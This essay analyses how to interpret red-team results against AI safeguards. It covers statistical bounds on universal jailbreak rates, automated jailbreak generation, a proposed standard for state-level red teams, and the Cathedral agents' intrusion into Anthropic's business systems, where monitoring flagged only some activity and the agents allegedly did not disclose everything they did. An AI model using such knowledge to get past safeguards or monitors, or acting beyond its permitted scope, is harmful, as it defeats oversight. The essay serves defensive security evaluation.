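Suppose expert testers attack a safeguard for 400 hours and never break it. If breaks come at random, at a constant rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none is:

*P(no breaks in 400 hours) = e^(−400λ)*

The testers' chance of finding nothing in 400 hours falls to 5 per cent when 400*λ* is about 3, which makes *λ* about 3/400, or 0.0075 breaks an hour. This rate is called the 95 per cent upper bound because at any higher rate, the testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. Attackers who are as skilled as the testers and put in 1,000 hours could therefore still expect up to 7.5 breaks.

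The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, because the bound is only the highest rate that the test did not rule out. The bound also falls slowly with more testing. The testers would have to work for 3,000 hours without success to lower it to one break per 1,000 hours.

Anthropic's bounty lasted about that long without producing a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the rate was roughly one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 in the public trial, which produced one. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and the questions had changed, but it shows that finding no universal jailbreak in the bounty was compatible with finding one soon afterwards.

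The owner also has to estimate how many hours attackers will spend. It would take only 500 people spending two hours each to reach a thousand hours, which is not much for a model with millions of users. If attackers spent 50,000 hours, the result of the same 400-hour test would be consistent with up to 375 breaks. One universal jailbreak posted online, though, may do more damage than hundreds that their finders keep private.

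The calculation assumes that attackers and testers are equally skilled. If attackers work twice as fast, the 7.5 becomes 15, and if they take five times as long, it becomes 1.5. Better tools can have the same effect as greater skill. AISI's best scaffolding reached a 25 per cent success rate on the institute's hacking tasks with about 13 per cent of the tokens that a basic version needed. If attackers had a similar advantage over the testers, the 7.5 would become nearly 60.

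The assumption of a constant rate is even less safe, because it treats 40 people working for ten hours each the same as one person working for 400. Suppose the only attack that works takes 30 hours to develop. None of the 40 testers could have found it, but 33 attackers who spent 30 hours each might all succeed. That would be more than four times the supposed maximum number of breaks, from only 990 hours of work in total. A red team should therefore report its longest individual effort as well as its total hours, and let some testers continue for as long as a patient attacker would.

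The rate can also change suddenly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours human testers spent before then are poor evidence about an attacker with such a tool. Automation also makes hours a less useful unit, since an attacker can run a thousand agents for one hour. When attacks are automated, testers should also record tokens or money spent, which lets them calculate the expected cost per success. The rate can also fall if the developer repairs a weakness or bans the accounts of people who keep trying.

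### A specification for the strongest red teams

Counting hours works worst for the strongest state attackers. Suppose a company pays for two person-years of expert testing, or about 3,600 hours, and the team finds no break. RAND's OC5 operation has 1,000 people, who would work about 1.8 million hours in a year. Under the formula, they could achieve up to 1,500 breaks. That number isn't a forecast, but it shows that a company can't buy enough hours to get much assurance against OC5. The team has to start with some of the access that such an attacker would eventually gain.

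According to the July 2026 agenda for the field by Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally hire red teams that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, though this is often expensive. No commercial team can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, and no general standard exists for tests at that level, so a developer's claim to have tested its defences against states could describe almost any test. The experts who helped set the agenda's priorities ranked writing a standard for OC5 tests second for cost-effectiveness.

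The specification would first give the number of testers, their expertise, how long they work and their operating budget. It would state the total effort in person-years, so that a company couldn't hire two people for a fortnight and claim to have complied. It would then state what help the team gets at the start, such as access to internal code, and how complex its malware may be.

The specification would also list the tactics the company has to allow. Gekker and colleagues include deceiving staff, running malicious code, testing physical security and using real or simulated human spies. Without a list, a company could forbid whichever tactic it fears most. The specification should also set out when the company must keep the test secret from its own security staff, as banks do in threat-led tests.

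Some targets are specific to AI companies. The team would attack the systems that run the model for customers, the pipeline that trains it, and the controls on training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). It would also test whether an intruder who took over the company's internal AI tools could use them to move faster. Few testers know both conventional security and AI systems well, so the specification would have to require a team that covers both.

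After the red team's test, the company would need deadlines for fixing the weaknesses found. As an example, Gekker and colleagues suggest two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by another test to check the repairs. The company would also need a rule for weaknesses that the team found but couldn't exploit, because a stronger attacker might exploit them. If the same kind of problem keeps appearing, the company may have to redesign the system instead of repairing each fault.

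Approved teams would earn money and reputation for finding serious problems, and successive tests would have to use different strategies. Both rules address teams' motivation, since a team paid a fixed fee has little reason to keep looking once it has enough for a respectable report.

The proposal is still an outline. Gekker and colleagues don't say how many person-years an OC5 test needs, which companies will argue about most. A red team with full access also holds the developer's passwords and a list of its weaknesses, which makes the team an attractive target for the states it imitates. The specification would therefore have to cover the red team's own security too.

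### What Cathedral's success proved

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral had attacked under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Cathedral's draft report, the agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

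Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day.

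The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Each has a reason to favour its own account, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He believed that many companies struggle with outside software that connects to their systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

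As with a misuse report, one well-documented success proves that such an attack is possible, and Anthropic's account agrees with Cathedral's on this point. But a single success is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would work. Cathedral could have tried many companies and announced only its best result. Even if it made only one attempt, that success is statistically compatible with a true success rate of only a few per cent.

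The 12-hour figure also leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If those took four days of continuous work, for instance, the successful stage was only about a ninth of the total. An attacker who went straight to the outside software would have saved those four days, and more attackers will probably start there after the publicity.

The case doesn't show whether an attacker could have gone on to steal Claude's weights. Cathedral says it limited what it accessed, so its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that it couldn't have. A real thief wouldn't have held back, but would have had to act before Anthropic cut off the access. A red team could settle the question by starting with the access Cathedral gained and trying to reach the weights, with the defenders free to respond. Research secrets are a more immediate worry than weights, because the Slack messages may already have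 contained some.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic says it has seen no sign that anyone else used the flaws. That is reassuring only if its monitoring system would have detected such use. The company said the system flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity. If it missed the rest, it could also have missed a quieter intruder.

Officials sometimes have to act on a single success before anyone has answered these questions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable in June 2026, and the White House soon decided to stop companies and individuals from using the model. The researchers had shown that skilled people could get past the safeguards, but whether the danger justified withdrawing the model also depended on how many others could, and how much they would gain beyond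 what they could get elsewhere. Also in June, there was a dispute over a red team's success against classified American networks, which reportedly came within hours. The Next Web (2026) describes it as an unsettling demonstration of speed and notes that it isn't evidence of a breach by an enemy.

### When to test again

A red team's result applies to one version of the defences and one set of attacking tools, so an owner should repeat the test when either changes. The clearest reason to retest is a new model. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through the AISI network where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. A company whose red team used GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't get in should repeat the attack with one of the newer models.

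Hours from the earlier test shouldn't count towards the new one. Suppose a team spends 400 hours with an old model and 50 with a new one, and never breaks the system. For attackers who have the new model, the upper bound is 3/50 breaks an hour, or 60 in 1,000 hours. Pooling all 450 hours would lower that bound to fewer than seven in 1,000 hours and make the system look far safer than the evidence supports.

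A developer needs to test the safeguards on each new model it builds, even if its previous model passed. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. A more capable model can be easier to misuse, for example if it can process a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't.

A new open-weight model is a reason to retest if it gives attackers a capability they could previously get only from a closed one. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, so test results now go out of date sooner. When a new model is released, the owner can first try it on the steps where earlier attacks failed, and run a full test only if it completes one of them.

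New information can make a test obsolete even when no new model has appeared. An investigation might reveal that a group has more money than the reference attacker, or someone might publish a way around a common safeguard. Software flaws also become public sooner after discovery than they used to. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. A software user who relies on a quarterly test could therefore face attackers who know about a flaw that was still secret at the last test.

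The owner should also retest after changing its own defences, including when it connects a new supplier's software. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through that kind of connection after failing for days against the company's own software.
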